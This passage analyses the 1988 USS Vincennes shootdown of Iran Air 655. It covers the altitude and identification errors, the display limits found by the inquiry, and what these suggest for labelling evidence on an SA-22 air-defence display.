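| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet when the first missile left | Descending, in the last reports |
| Reply to the identification query | A code in a mode that civilian and military aircraft both use | A code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Type of aircraft | Not something the system could determine | F-14 |

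The large screens used by the captain and his senior staff could show a track's label, course and speed, but not its real-time altitude, which was on small read-outs at individual consoles. A crew member had added the mistaken label "F-14", which appeared on a large screen. The captain did not normally use his own read-out and was busy with the gunboats. His air-warfare adviser had one directly in front of him but passed on a subordinate's report of a descent without checking it.

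The inquiry could not fully explain that report. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress distort information to fit what they already expect. The subordinate may also have confused altitude with distance. The two figures were similar at one point, when the aircraft was 12 nautical miles away at about 12,000 feet, but only the distance was falling.

The error persisted after the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public the plane had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet. The ship had reported 7,800 feet, but the US Department of Defense inquiry found that the aircraft was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

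The F-14 identification shows why Koch's question about the deciding sensor matters. The identification came from a separate device that sends queries towards a chosen area. The operator had selected the airliner's track, but for almost 90 seconds the device kept listening near the airport, where it probably picked up a reply code from a military aircraft on the ground. The code appeared only briefly, and the combat system never linked it to the airliner's track. A display that showed which device had received the code, where it was listening and how often it had received the code would have made clear how weak the evidence was.

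One officer stood up and suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the identification stayed the same. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but chose to wait, which gave the crew more time. The altitude reports he received were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, and only later reports described a descent.

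The inquiry recommended changing the large screen so that it could show altitude, and looking for a way to make the identification device follow the selected track. Crowe also wanted the words "ascending" or "descending" considered for the large screen. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, said the Navy would modify the displays. For the SA-22, the equivalent would be to show evidence such as "no radar emission" or "out of sight for 40 seconds" beside the label on the main screen, so that the operator would not have to open the dialogue to see it.

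The senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. He added that without the F-14 label, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted the same way. If he was right, a better display might not have saved the airliner, because the crew was already treating an unidentified aircraft as hostile.
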